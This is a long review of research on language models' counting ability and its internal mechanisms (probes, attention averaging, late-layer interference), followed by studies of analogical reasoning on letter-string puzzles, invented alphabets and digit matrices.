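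Jia and colleagues let models place numbered tags on the image to see where the count went wrong. In crowded photographs, Gemini 3.1 Pro skipped about 29% of the objects and tagged fewer than 2% twice. The tags rarely improved accuracy. They clearly improved one model's accuracy on photographs with few objects, from 66% to 79%, but lowered GPT-5 mini's accuracy on the dots by 30 points because it often put its tags in the wrong place.

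Larger image collections give similar results for slightly older models. *UNICBench* (Rong, Han and colleagues, 2026) used 5,300 images, some with hundreds of people or trees. GPT-5 gave the exact number on 17% of the questions and came within 10% of it on 32%. Its average error was 2.5 on images with up to 10 objects, 11 on those with 11 to 100, and 312 on those with more than 100. Exact match is a harsh measure here, because being within 10% would be good enough for most uses of a crowd estimate.

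### Direct answers, written counts and code

A model may do badly on a counting task because it can't count or because it answers without counting. Hou, Zorzi and Testolin (2025), in *Sequential Enumeration in Large Language Models*, varied the instructions to separate these two causes. They asked five models to say how many letters or words were in a sequence, or to write a sequence of a given length, with targets from 10 to 100. They told the models to count with visible marks, to count only "in your mind", or not to count, or they left the method open.

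When told to count visibly while writing a row, every model numbered or grouped its items, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no mistakes in their valid answers. When models were free to choose a method, only one answer in this task showed systematic counting. The instruction mattered most for Llama 70B. Its average error over both tasks was 21% of the target with visible counting, 69% with a free choice of method, and 132% when counting was forbidden. Hou and colleagues conclude that models don't count spontaneously. That holds for their visible answers, but GPT-5 reasons before it answers and could have counted while reasoning.

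Counting an existing row was harder than writing a new one, even with marks. A model can number the items of a new row as it writes them. To count an existing row, it usually copied the row first, and either the copying or the counting could fail. In one answer, GPT-4.1 correctly copied "storm" 60 times in six lines of ten, but miscounted the lines as seven and answered 70. In another, it counted its copy correctly but had copied the wrong number of letters.

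*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) offers a simple account of when written steps help. It treats a direct answer as an estimate whose noise grows in proportion to the count $N$. If the noise at a count of one is $\sigma$, rounding gives the exact number with probability

$$2\Phi\left(\frac{1}{2\sigma N}\right) - 1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A written count instead takes $N$ steps, each of which fails with probability $\gamma$, so it succeeds with probability $(1-\gamma)^N$ if nothing else goes wrong. With made-up values of 0.02 for $\sigma$ and 0.01 for $\gamma$:

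| True count | Direct answer | Written count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 99% | 90% |
| 25 | 68% | 78% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 100 | 20% | 37% |

Writing out the steps makes models slightly worse at small counts and better at large ones. Neither curve is steep enough to match Dai and Fan's rows, so this account probably doesn't cover every kind of counting.

It also assumes that the model actually takes the steps. In the dot experiment, Gemini 3.7 Flash stayed accurate up to 150 dots when it gave only a number, but only up to 80 when told to think step by step. Jia and colleagues read its 30 written answers for images with 80 or more dots. The six that tallied row by row were all exact. The other 24 added up estimates for separate regions of the image, and only eight were exact. The direct answers also involved reasoning. At 150 dots, the model used 3,146 hidden reasoning tokens before giving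 its number.

Dai and Fan tested 77 models on rows of identical symbols, with and without reasoning. The median change in capacity was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens when reasoning. They argue that a note such as "40 so far" is useless if the model can't tell which item was the fortieth. In 434 of 697 failed attempts, the final number didn't follow from the written reasoning. Some models did gain, including several from DeepSeek that could count only 10 to 15 items without reasoning. Models that gained nothing on counting could often handle longer tasks with distinct steps. Claude Sonnet 5, with a capacity of about 90 items, could follow a chain of about 300 links from one word to the next.

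When a model can run code, the computer does the counting and the model only has to write a suitable program. In 30 trials, Hou and colleagues asked GPT-5 for code to count the "letters or words" in a string. Only 11 of the programs could handle both kinds of string, and 10 of those were always right. Most of the others needed the user to specify letters or words, which is a reasonable response to a vague request. Code is probably the best choice for someone who just needs the number.

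A direct answer and a written count are both the model's own work, since its parameters produce every step. They should still be reported separately, because a direct answer measures what the model can do without notes, while a written count also depends on whether it follows a procedure. A count from code shows what the model and a computer can do together. Dai and Fan switched tools off, so the capacities they measured are not upper limits for a model with a code interpreter.

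### Whether counting jumps with scale

None of these studies gives good evidence of a sudden rise in accuracy with model size. Hou and colleagues compared Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and found that accuracy rose gradually from about 10% to 24%, while the average error fell from over 200 to around 70. Part of the gain came from following the answer format more often. Hou and colleagues counted badly formatted answers as wrong, and only 76% of the smallest model's answers were valid, compared with 93% of the largest's. Among valid answers alone, accuracy would have risen from about 13% to 26%. These results show no sudden jump, though three sizes are too few to rule out one in between.

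In Dai and Fan's data, capacity correlates with the number of parameters at 0.69 across the 103 models whose size is public. Newer models are often worse than older ones from the same company. Claude Opus 4.6 could count about 620 items, and its successor, Opus 4.7, fewer than 160. The median for models released in 2026 was 56, up from 35 for 2023, but the 2023 figure comes from only four models. The best candidate for a jump is at the bottom of the range, where Llama 3.2 went from 2 items with 1 billion parameters to 24 with 3 billion. Each of these two models was scanned only once, and the interval for the larger one runs from 8 to 25.

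A test with rows of a single length could suggest a jump in ability that isn't there. The Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters had capacities of 20, 32 and 36. On rows of 26 items, the smallest would nearly always fail and the other two would usually succeed, so the ability would seem to appear between 4 and 12 billion parameters. On rows of 34, it would seem to appear between 12 and 27 billion. Each model fails so abruptly as rows get longer that even a modest increase in capacity can take the score on a fixed test from near zero to near 100%.

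## Counting: what happens inside the model

A language model turns each token of a prompt into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately. Finally, the output weights turn the last token's vector into a score for every possible next token. Counting can fail at any of these stages. The tokens may obscure the items the model has to count, attention may lose information about how many there are, or the later layers may fail to turn an accurate internal count into the right number.

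### Letters inside tokens

The usual explanation for the "strawberry" mistake is that tokens hide a word's letters. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this "tokenizer blindness" in *TASE*. They tested over 20 models on ten tasks in English, Chinese and Korean, such as counting the letters in a word or the parts of a Chinese character. People averaged 89%, while the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 66%. Models did especially badly on tasks about the inner structure of words and characters, which fits this explanation. But one of those tasks was to recognize a character drawn as a grid of zeros and ones. Tokens don't hide any spelling there, so part of the gap probably has another cause.

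Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, tested whether models lack information about a word's letters. They gave twelve models with 2 to 9 billion parameters prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", with correct answers split evenly among 1, 2 and 3. Most models scored close to the 33% they would get by guessing. The researchers then fitted probes, simple predictors that estimate a quantity from a model's activations (its internal vectors). Using activations from the early and middle layers, the probes could predict how often a letter occurred, even in words not used to fit them. Tokenization forces a model to learn the spelling of each token separately, but these models had evidently learned much of it and still answered wrongly.

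Tokenization explains even less about lists. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* gave seven open models the same 1,300 prompts, with 20 lists for each combination of 13 lengths and five kinds of item. Random strings, such as mixes of consonants and digits, took about four times as many tokens per item as common words, yet every model counted them more accurately, by 7 to 24 percentage points. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, scored 92% on random strings and 70% on common words. This rules out the idea that more tokens always make counting harder. It doesn't show that splitting items into more tokens helps, because random strings also look less alike than common words do.

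### What attention loses by averaging

An attention head gives each token $i$ a score $s_i$ and collects information $v_i$ from all of them as

$$z = \frac{\sum_i e^{s_i} v_i}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}.$$

The weights add up to one, so $z$ is an average, not a total. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) show why this matters in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*. If the whole list is repeated, every term appears twice in both the numerator and the denominator, so the factors of two cancel and $z$ stays the same. A model that had only this average could tell that half the animals in a list are cats, but not whether there are 5 cats or 10. *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) illustrates the same point with the strings "10" and "1100", which such a model would represent identically.

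Real models can get around this because they also have information about each token's position. Suppose a head attends equally to the $c$ copies of a word and to nothing else, so each copy gets a weight of $1/c$. If one copy carries a distinguishing mark, such as being the last, the mark appears in the head's output with strength $1/c$, and an MLP can convert that back into $c$. The MLP needs more precision as the count grows, because going from 5 copies to 6 changes $1/c$ by 0.033, but going from 50 to 51 changes it by only 0.0004. Yehudai and colleagues prove that the MLP's width must grow in proportion to the length of the text for this to work. A model of fixed size that counts this way will therefore fail on long enough inputs.

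Another method is to keep a separate tally for every token in the vocabulary. If the vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, each token can have a direction at right angles to all the others, and a single layer can keep an exact tally. With fewer dimensions, the directions overlap, and the tally for "cat" includes a little of the tally for "dog". Language models always have fewer dimensions than tokens. Qwen3-8B, for example, has 4,096 dimensions and about 152,000 tokens.

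Yehudai and colleagues also derive a limit that holds for any method. For a model with $d$ dimensions and a vocabulary of $m$ tokens, there is always some input of $N+1$ tokens on which the error is at least

$$\frac{N}{2} - \frac{K R}{m^{1/d}-1},$$

where $R$ is the greatest length of an input vector and $K$ limits how strongly the output can react to a small change in the input. This limit says little about real models. With Qwen3-8B's dimensions and vocabulary, $m^{1/d}-1$ is about 0.003, so the bound is $N/2 - 343KR$. For a list of 100 items that is negative, and so rules nothing out, unless $KR$ is below about 0.15.

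In the same paper's experiments, small networks with 16 to 64 dimensions got worse at counting as the vocabulary grew, until they did no better than guessing. Adding layers and heads only delayed this. Networks trained on sequences of 50 tokens also failed on longer ones. Among four language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5 made much smaller errors than Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2. Yehudai and colleagues attribute this to Qwen and Phi's training on code, mathematics and logic. If they are right, training makes a large difference within the limits of the architecture. A large vocabulary can't explain why models lose count of rows like "a, a, a", which contain only two kinds of token.

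### Probes and the output weights

A probe for counting usually has the form $\hat{n} = w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the vector at some layer and $\hat{n}$ is the predicted count. Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ on prompts whose true counts they know, then test the probe on other prompts. They often report $R^2$, which is the share of the variation in the true counts that the probe accounts for and equals 1 when the predictions are perfect.

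In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) asked language models questions such as how many cats a passage mentions, with dogs and other animals as distractions. In Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-410M, probes recovered the count with an $R^2$ above 0.99. The true counts were 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12 in equal numbers, so an $R^2$ of 0.99 means a typical error of about 0.4. Some of these probes averaged the vectors at every mention of the animal, whereas the model has to find the mentions itself. But a probe on the last token of the prompt, from which the model answers, also gave the right count 96% of the time after rounding.

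Qwen3-8B itself was right far less often, which Garcia explains by the angle between the direction that encodes the count and the output weights for the digits. A digit's score is $w_k \cdot h$, where $w_k$ is that digit's row of the output weights and $h$ is the model's vector. If $h$ moves a distance $\delta$ in the count direction, the score changes by $\delta\,\lVert w_k\rVert\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between that direction and $w_k$. Garcia measured cosines of at most 0.032, with an average of 0.016, compared with 0.013 for random directions and 0.115 for a probe for the token the model was about to write. The count direction is therefore almost at right angles to the digit rows, so a larger count barely changes any digit's score directly.

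Garcia tried two repairs. One retrained only the output rows for the digits 1 to 9. The other used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to existing weights, to adjust how attention selects and passes on information.

| Qwen3-8B | Best of the nine digits | Free generation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified | 13.7% | 7.2% |
| Nine digit rows retrained | 60.7% | 0% |
| Attention adjusted | 96.0% | 83.1% |

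In the middle column, Garcia compared only the scores of the nine digits. In free generation, the digits also had to outscore every other token, and spaces and line breaks tended to score highest. When Garcia limited free generation to digits, the model with retrained rows scored 59%. The 83.1% is the average of five runs trained on a mix of tasks, which scored between 71.5% and 89.0%. Three runs trained only on counting things in passages scored between 94.5% and 97.0%.

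The attention repair fits poorly with the geometric explanation. The model usually answered correctly after the repair, even though the count direction in an early layer was still almost at right angles to the digit rows (the cosine went from 0.009 to 0.007). Later layers normally convert information into a form that the output weights can use, so an early count doesn't need to point toward the digits. Both repairs also involved training on counting examples, which may have taught the model something new rather than just letting it output an answer it already had. The baseline is also uncertain, since the unmodified model scored anywhere from 0.1% to 38.8% in free generation, depending on the prompt format and the number of tokens allowed.

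### Counts that get lost in the late layers

The seven models in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* made different kinds of mistakes on identical prompts. Qwen2.5-32B, which tended to answer with even numbers, was right on every list of 10 common words but on only 5% of lists of 11. Llama 3.1-70B's wrong answers were nearly always too low, and OLMo 2-32B repeatedly gave the same few mid-range numbers. A shared limit in tokenization or attention would more likely have produced similar mistakes across models, with accuracy falling steadily as lists got longer.

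When these models answered wrongly, a probe on the last layer still recovered the true count 85% to 96% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the counts as a control, the probe's accuracy was only about 7%. Another probe, fitted to the models' wrong answers, predicted those answers only 40% to 76% of the time. A linear probe could therefore recover the true count more reliably than the number the model was about to write.

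The researchers next tried to correct the Qwen models' errors. A late MLP seemed to push the answer toward the wrong number, so they multiplied its output by −0.5. This corrected 20% of the errors on odd-length lists in the 32-billion-parameter model and 25% in the 14-billion one. Overall, however, the change broke 182 answers in the larger model and fixed only 84. Gemma 2-27B also tends to turn odd counts into even ones, but the same change corrected only 5.5% of its errors. Two models can therefore make the same mistake for different internal reasons, so a repair found in one needs to be tested in the other.

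Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, found similar late interference in a simpler task. When asked to count the word "apple" written ten times with spaces between, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B always answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B always answered 14. Putting commas between the words corrected the answers of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each word was exactly one token, so the errors were not caused by words being split into several tokens. Attention was spread over the list about as evenly as in a control condition.

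To find where the wrong number came from, Venkatesh used the logit lens, which applies the output weights to an intermediate layer to show which token the model would favor if it stopped there. In Llama-3.2-1B, the top-ranked number was 12 until an MLP at layer 14 of 16 changed it to 8. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the correct count, 10, briefly ranked first before a later MLP restored 14. Venkatesh concludes that a late MLP overwrites the correct count, and switching off the block that wrote the wrong number changed the answer. But only the larger model fits this description closely, because the MLP in the smaller one replaced a number that was already wrong.

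The letter-counting models that Datta and colleagues studied also went wrong in their late layers. The researchers used activation patching, which copies activations from one prompt into a run on another prompt with a different answer. If copying a component's activations makes the first prompt's answer more likely, that component helps to produce it. A few components, mainly MLPs in the last two layers, made the right answer less likely. Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered 1 regardless of the word, which would be a reasonable guess for a letter in an ordinary word.

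In long rows of identical symbols, the internal count becomes less exact. Dai and Fan fitted probes to six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. On rows that a model could count, the early-layer probe gave the exact number 69% to 96% of the time, and accuracy dropped by 20 to 50 percentage points by the last layer. On rows too long for the model to count, the early-layer reading still rose with the true count in five of the six models, but only 0.3 to 0.5 times as fast as on shorter rows. The last-layer reading fell as the row grew, and no probe could read the exact count of these longer rows. When a model answers 12 for a list of 11 words, the right number may still be present inside it, but for a long row only a rough estimate of the length remains.

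### Whether the model uses a readable count

A successful probe shows that the count can be worked out from the activations, but the model may work it out differently or not at all. The probe may also be reading something else that varies with the count. In Venkatesh's lists, every extra "apple" made the prompt one token longer, so a probe could have read the prompt's length instead. Venkatesh also fitted the repeated-word probes to only 13 prompts per model. Dai and Fan separated count from length by mixing the target items with varying numbers of other items. Their probes could still read both count and length, along nearly perpendicular directions, so length can't account for all of these results.

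A probe may also work only over the range of counts used to fit it. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* fitted a probe to lists of 3 to 10 items and tried it on lists of 11 to 15. The probe predicted about 10 for all of them and was never right. When the fitting data left out only one length from 11 to 14, the probe got that length right more than 70% of the time. The activations seem to place nearby counts in order, but they have no single direction along which the count keeps growing.

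The most direct test of whether a model uses the count a probe finds in its activations is to change that count and see whether the answer changes. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* had models count short records scattered through a long text. When the models answered without reasoning, a probe could predict the number of records so far with an $R^2$ of 0.91 in Qwen3-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. But shifting the activations at the last record along the probe's direction didn't reliably raise or lower the answer. That test used only ten prompts per model, all with three records.

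Dai and Fan got the same result at the last token of the prompt, where changing the count that a probe could read almost never changed the answer. When they shifted the count at every item of the row, from the middle layers on, the answer moved in three of the six models, by 0.2 to 0.5 for each unit of shift. They also replaced the activations of the last 8 to 12 items with those from a row of a different length and let the model continue with new items. The final answer continued exactly from the other row's count in 10 of 13 cases with gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 with Gemma-4-26B, and 7 of 18 with gpt-oss-120b. These models did use an internal count, which they kept in the activations of the items, and the count at the last token was largely a by-product.

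The clearest case of a model using a count comes from line breaking. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of fixed width. If lines hold 50 characters and the current line has 42, the word "aluminum" doesn't fit, because it needs nine characters including the space before it, so the model has to start a new line. The word "tin" would fit. To get this right, the model must track how many characters are in the line, although it receives only tokens.

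The character counts lie along a curve that twists through about six dimensions, although a probe read the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, which suggests a straight line. A straight line for 150 positions would have to be very long to keep neighboring counts apart, and a curve takes up less room. The curve also makes it easy to compare the current position with the width of earlier lines. Certain attention heads rotate the curve so that the two line up when only a few characters remain. Several heads do this at different distances from the end of the line, and together they estimate the space left.

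Gurnee and colleagues replaced the part of the activations that encodes the count with its average value for another count, which changed whether the model predicted a line break. Removing that part harmed predictions of line breaks much more than it harmed other predictions. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose, without changing the length of the line, also made the model much less likely to predict a line break, while most of 180 other two-character insertions had only a moderate effect. Some attention heads that attend to the start of the line also respond to "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes.

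This internal count is an estimate. Attention heads in the first layer multiply the number of tokens since the last line break by the average token length, about four characters, and correct for unusually long or short tokens. Probes after the second layer were typically off by about five characters despite the high $R^2$. That is accurate enough for many line breaks, but an answer five too high would be wrong in a counting test.

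### How written steps divide the work

When people count, each number depends on the one before. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) points out that a layer processes all tokens in parallel and so can't count this way. The model can pass results from layer to layer, but a list may have more items than the model has layers. Writing out the steps removes this limit because the model reads each number it writes before producing the next. For letter counting, *Counting on Thinking* (2026) found that models in reasoning mode go back over the letters and write down running totals, which they attend to when they give the final answer.

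*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* compared counting with and without reasoning inside Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Without reasoning, certain attention heads attend to all the records at once when the model is about to answer. With reasoning, other heads attend mainly to the next record on the list, and the model writes it down before moving on. In Qwen, on texts with ten records, a simple classifier used the activations to identify which record the model had reached. It was right 98% of the time with reasoning and 46% without.

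Interventions confirmed that the written list matters. When the researchers switched off the heads that look up the next record, Qwen failed to list the next item 60 percentage points more often and Gemma 80 points more often. Switching off random heads in the same layers raised the failure rates by 10 and 7 points. The researchers then let the models finish their lists and erased the activations of either the original records or the written list. Erasing the records left accuracy at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma, while erasing the list cut it to 1% and 15%, which suggests that the models relied mainly on the list when answering.

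The models also seem to keep their place internally, even in lists without numbers. The researchers copied the activations of a later record in the list, say the sixth, into an earlier position. Qwen then continued with the seventh record in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30, compared with none and two in the controls. Both nearly always continued correctly from there. However, the copied activations also contained the record itself, so the models may have continued from a particular city rather than from the number six.

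To test whether training on written steps produces this behavior, the same researchers trained two small networks from scratch to count three kinds of letter in scrambled Shakespeare. The networks had the same design and number of training steps. The one that learned to list each letter before giving the total reached 95% accuracy, while the one that learned to answer directly stalled at 21%. For larger models, an instruction may be enough. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* reports that Qwen2.5-32B, Gemma 2-27B and OLMo 2-32B all scored at least 97% when told to list the items before answering.

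### What may not carry over to the strongest models

Nobody has published comparable measurements inside the strongest models of 2026. Outsiders can't fit probes to a model whose parameters are secret, so all the models in these studies are open except Claude 3.5 Haiku. Most of the open models have fewer than 80 billion parameters, and the largest, gpt-oss-120b, is far behind the best current models in overall ability.

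Some of the faults may disappear as models improve. In Venkatesh's study, the Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters counted ten apples correctly, and no late MLP replaced their answer. In the probing experiment, Qwen2.5-72B got 89% of the common-word lists right, compared with 70% for the 32-billion-parameter version, and was much less biased toward even numbers. But Datta and colleagues saw the same suppression of letter counts at 9 billion parameters as at 2 billion.

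Most of the experiments also made the model answer at once, whereas the strongest models usually reason first. An intervention that controls an immediate answer may have little effect when the model reasons first. Dai and Fan showed this with a task in which Gemma-4-26B tracked objects as they swapped places. Replacing the activations of the last swap changed the model's answer, but with reasoning on, the model reread the list of swaps and undid the change in 38 of 39 cases. Rereading helps less with identical symbols, and even the best models lose count of those after about 600 items. Gemini 3.7 Flash tends to drop exactly 100 while getting the last digit right, which would fit a partly intact internal count, but only Google could check that with a probe.

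## Analogy: puzzles, invented alphabets and internal mechanisms

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed letter-string problems as a simple setting for studying analogy, in which a solver finds a relation in one case and applies it to another. For example, if "abc" becomes "abd", what does "ijk" become? Most people answer "ijl", because they take the rule to be "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet". Few people choose "ijd", although it fits the rule "replace the last letter with d". Accuracy on these problems therefore means how often a solver gives the answer that the researchers consider the most abstract.

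### GPT-3 against college students

In a 2023 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Webb and colleagues compared GPT-3 with people on four kinds of problem. The table gives GPT-3's odds of a right answer divided by people's odds, so a figure above 1 means that GPT-3 did better.

| Task | Example | People | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digit matrices, written answer | 2 3 4 / 3 4 5 / 4 5 ? | 40 students | 1.88 |
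| Digit matrices, multiple choice | As above, with options | 40 students | 6.27 |
| Letter strings | abcd → abce, ijkl → ? | 57 students | 1.76 |
| Word analogies | hot : cold :: wet : ? | 57 online participants on the main test | None given |
| Stories | Which of two stories has the same causal structure as a third? | 54 students | 0.37 |

If people get 60% of a set of problems right, an odds ratio of 1.88 means GPT-3 gets 74% right. On the word analogies, GPT-3 matched or beat people on three of four sets and did slightly worse on the fourth. These comparisons are with the average person, but the best student solved every digit matrix.

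Webb and colleagues modeled the digit matrices on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known intelligence test that uses shapes. Some matrices follow a single rule, as in the table, while others combine up to three rules or require the solver to merge the digits of two cells. Some letter-string problems were also harder because the solver had to adapt the rule. For example, if "abcd" becomes "abce", then "iijjkkll" becomes "iijjkkmm" and "cold cool warm" becomes "cold cool hot".

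GPT-3 tended to be less accurate on the problems that the students found harder. Its accuracy correlated with theirs at 0.70 across types of letter-string problem and at 0.39 across types of matrix problem. Webb and colleagues suggested that GPT-3 might have developed mechanisms similar to those behind human analogy. The correlations also fit a more mundane explanation that Hodel and West offer in *Response*, which is that people write down fewer solutions to hard problems, so a model has fewer to learn from.

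GPT-3 did worst on the stories. When the stories being compared had different characters and settings, it did not choose the right one significantly more often than chance. By comparison, 15 of the 54 students made no mistakes in the whole task. GPT-4 did better in an early test.

Webb and colleagues also ran informal, unscored trials on a few problems that require using an analogy. In one, a doctor wants to destroy a tumor with radiation, but a ray strong enough to do so would also harm healthy tissue. The intended solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions. GPT-3 proposed injecting a radiation source instead. It gave the intended solution only when the prompt included a story about a general who splits up his army and attacks a fortress along several roads. When the researchers added two irrelevant stories, GPT-3 missed the analogy until they told it to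 consider the stories, and people tend to behave the same way. GPT-3 failed on a problem about moving gumballs between bowls with household objects. It could match the parts of the problem to those of a helpful story, but its plans made no mechanical sense.

In 2025, de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli replicated the main result with another company's model. They gave the digit matrices to Mixtral-8x7B, whose parameters are public, and confirmed the direction and statistical significance of the original effects.

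### Invented alphabets

The English alphabet appears in order in many texts, and some web pages discuss letter-string problems, so GPT-3 might have learned its answers from similar material. One way to check is with counterfactual tasks, a term that *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) introduced for familiar tasks with one convention changed. For example, 45 plus 36 is 81 in ordinary arithmetic but 82 in base 9, where a carry happens at nine. *Reasoning or Reciting?* tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 on both versions of a range of tasks. On most of the changed tasks, the models beat chance but did worse than on the usual version, which suggests that they had learned something general along with habits tied to the usual conventions.

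The obvious way to change a letter-string puzzle is to reorder the alphabet. Suppose the new order is m q d t a w k, and the task is to change "taw" in the same way that "mqd" changes to "mqt". In this order t comes right after d, so the rule is still to replace the last letter with the next one. The letter after w is k, so the answer is "tak". A solver who used the ordinary alphabet would answer "tax", and one who copied the new letter would answer "tat".

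Hodel and West put all 26 letters in a random order and widened the step from one letter to two. In the short alphabet above, "mqd" would then become "mqa", and "qdt" would become "qdw". They tested GPT-3 on 50 problems of each of six types and compared it with 121 students. GPT-3 scored below 10% on four types: extending a sequence, moving its last letter forward, moving its first letter back, and replacing a letter that breaks the sequence. It stayed near its original level only when deleting a repeated letter or sorting the letters, which both require only letters already in the string. The students did about equally well on the ordinary and the altered problems.

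Changing the order and the step together makes it harder to tell which caused the drop. Hodel and West did test the new order alone, to check that GPT-3 understood the format. GPT-3 kept at least 30% of its original accuracy on all problem types but one, though 30% is a lenient standard.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, making seven alphabets for each number, and also replaced letters with symbols. They tested three GPT models and 263 people. The table averages over the ordinary and altered alphabets, although in some cases they did not use symbols for the harder problems. Each adaptation is one extra step between the example and the question, such as doubling letters or reversing their order.

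| Adaptations needed | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75% | 49% | 35% | 45% |
| One | 36% | 33% | 18% | 27% |
| Two | 32% | 19% | 13% | 22% |
| Three | 26% | 16% | 8% | 20% |

On the simplest problems, people were about equally accurate with every alphabet, while the models did much worse with unfamiliar ones, especially those made of symbols. On the hardest problems, both did poorly with every alphabet. People also lost a lot of accuracy when they had to make one adaptation in a symbol alphabet. The claim that people can handle unfamiliar alphabets and models can't is therefore well supported for simple problems, but much less so for hard ones.

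### The reply about counting

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) attributed the drop to difficulty with counting. They argued that with an unfamiliar alphabet, a solver has to convert letters into positions by counting along a list, which language models are known to do badly. The analogy is easy once the positions are known. In the short alphabet, "mqd → mqt" becomes "1 2 3 → 1 2 4" and "taw" becomes 4 5 6, so the answer is 4 5 7, or "tak".

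They tested this on Hodel and West's shuffled alphabet with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. GPT-4 alone solved 22% of the problems. With code, its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of about 200 people recruited online. Asking GPT-4 to write out its reasoning without code helped, but its accuracy stayed well below that of both the people and the version with code. When the researchers told the code-writing version not to use code, its accuracy fell to 22.5%, so the gain came from running code. GPT-4 also gave the correct distance between two letters of the alphabet only 10.8% of the time, though the letters were never more than two places apart.

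The preprint of the reply, which Webb and colleagues posted in 2024, gives more detail on a first round of 120 problems. GPT-4 with code made 50 errors, an accuracy of 58%, plus or minus about nine points. It made no errors when it had to extend a sequence or advance the last letter by one step. It missed all 20 problems that asked it to repair a sequence and 14 of the 20 that asked it to sort one. It also missed nine of the ten that asked it to extend a sequence with a two-letter step. In those nine cases, it assumed a step of one instead of using code to measure it.

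Many of the errors followed a different but valid rule. In the invented alphabet m q d t a w k, for example, changing "mtdqa" to "mqdta" could mean sorting the letters or swapping the second and fourth. Sorting turns "wdtaq" into "qdtaw", the only answer counted as correct, while swapping gives "watdq". In the published version, 38% of GPT-4's errors fitted an alternative rule of this kind, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

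Webb and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4 might have seen the problems in training, because Hodel and West had put them online before that version's training data ended. GPT-4 with code did about as well on a new shuffled alphabet as it had before. Without code, an older GPT-4 whose training data ended before the problems appeared did about as badly as the newer one. GPT-4's success with code is therefore probably not due to memorized answers.

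Lewis and Mitchell object that nobody needs to know that w is the sixth letter to see that k comes next. When they had asked models directly for the letter before or after a given one, GPT-4 got the next letter right every time and the previous letter right 97% of the time, even where letters had moved. They add that counting and subtracting positions defeats the purpose of letter-string problems, which Hofstadter and Mitchell had designed to involve no arithmetic.

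The two checks test different steps of the problem. A solver first has to notice that t is one place after d, then find the letter one place after w. Lewis and Mitchell's question tests only the second step, which is easy because the next letter comes right after the given one in the prompt. Webb and colleagues' question about distances tests the first step, and GPT-4 was very bad at it. So GPT-4 could apply "take the next letter" but often couldn't tell that this was the rule. Whether that is a failure of counting or of analogy depends partly on how analogy is defined, since noticing the relation is much of what people mean by the word.

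Webb and colleagues write that in the code experiment GPT-4 used code only to convert letters into positions, but in the worked example in their preprint it also used code to apply the rule and build the answer. GPT-4 found the rule itself by comparing two lists of numbers. This shows that it could solve the analogy once the letters had become numbers, a format familiar from its training. Webb and colleagues accept that description and reply that people also solve unfamiliar problems by turning them into familiar ones. A cleaner test would give each letter's position in the prompt and have the model do the rest without code.

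People's results vary with who takes the test, so whether a model's score on this task is "human-level" depends on which people it is compared with. Before Hodel and West ran their test, Webb, the first author of the 2023 study, had told them to expect people to find the altered problems much harder too, but their students did not find them much harder. When Webb and colleagues gave the shuffled alphabet to people recruited online, however, accuracy was clearly lower with the two-letter step than with the one-letter step.

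### Matrices and stories

Lewis and Mitchell's later tests don't involve an alphabet, so the counting reply doesn't cover them. In the original digit matrices, the missing cell is always at the bottom right. Lewis and Mitchell moved it to a random position, as in this one:

| | | |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 8 | ? | 8 |

They also made a version with symbols in place of digits, and compared two GPT models with 301 people.

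| | Original | Gap moved | Symbols |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 72% | 77% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 48% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 48% | 79% |

Replacing the digits had little effect on people's or the models' scores. Moving the gap did not affect people's scores but lowered both models' by 33 points. GPT-3.5 may have misread the layout, because it identified the gap in only six of nine positions in a simple matrix, while GPT-4 identified it in all nine.

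The result from moving the gap is probably Lewis and Mitchell's best evidence. When the gap comes last, the answer is the next piece of text, which a language model is trained to supply, but when it comes earlier, the model has to use what follows it. A good part of the models' success on the original matrices seems to have depended on the gap coming last. The symbol version counts in the models' favor, since it shows that they weren't relying on familiar digits. However, it left out the problems in which digits rise or fall, because symbols have no natural order.

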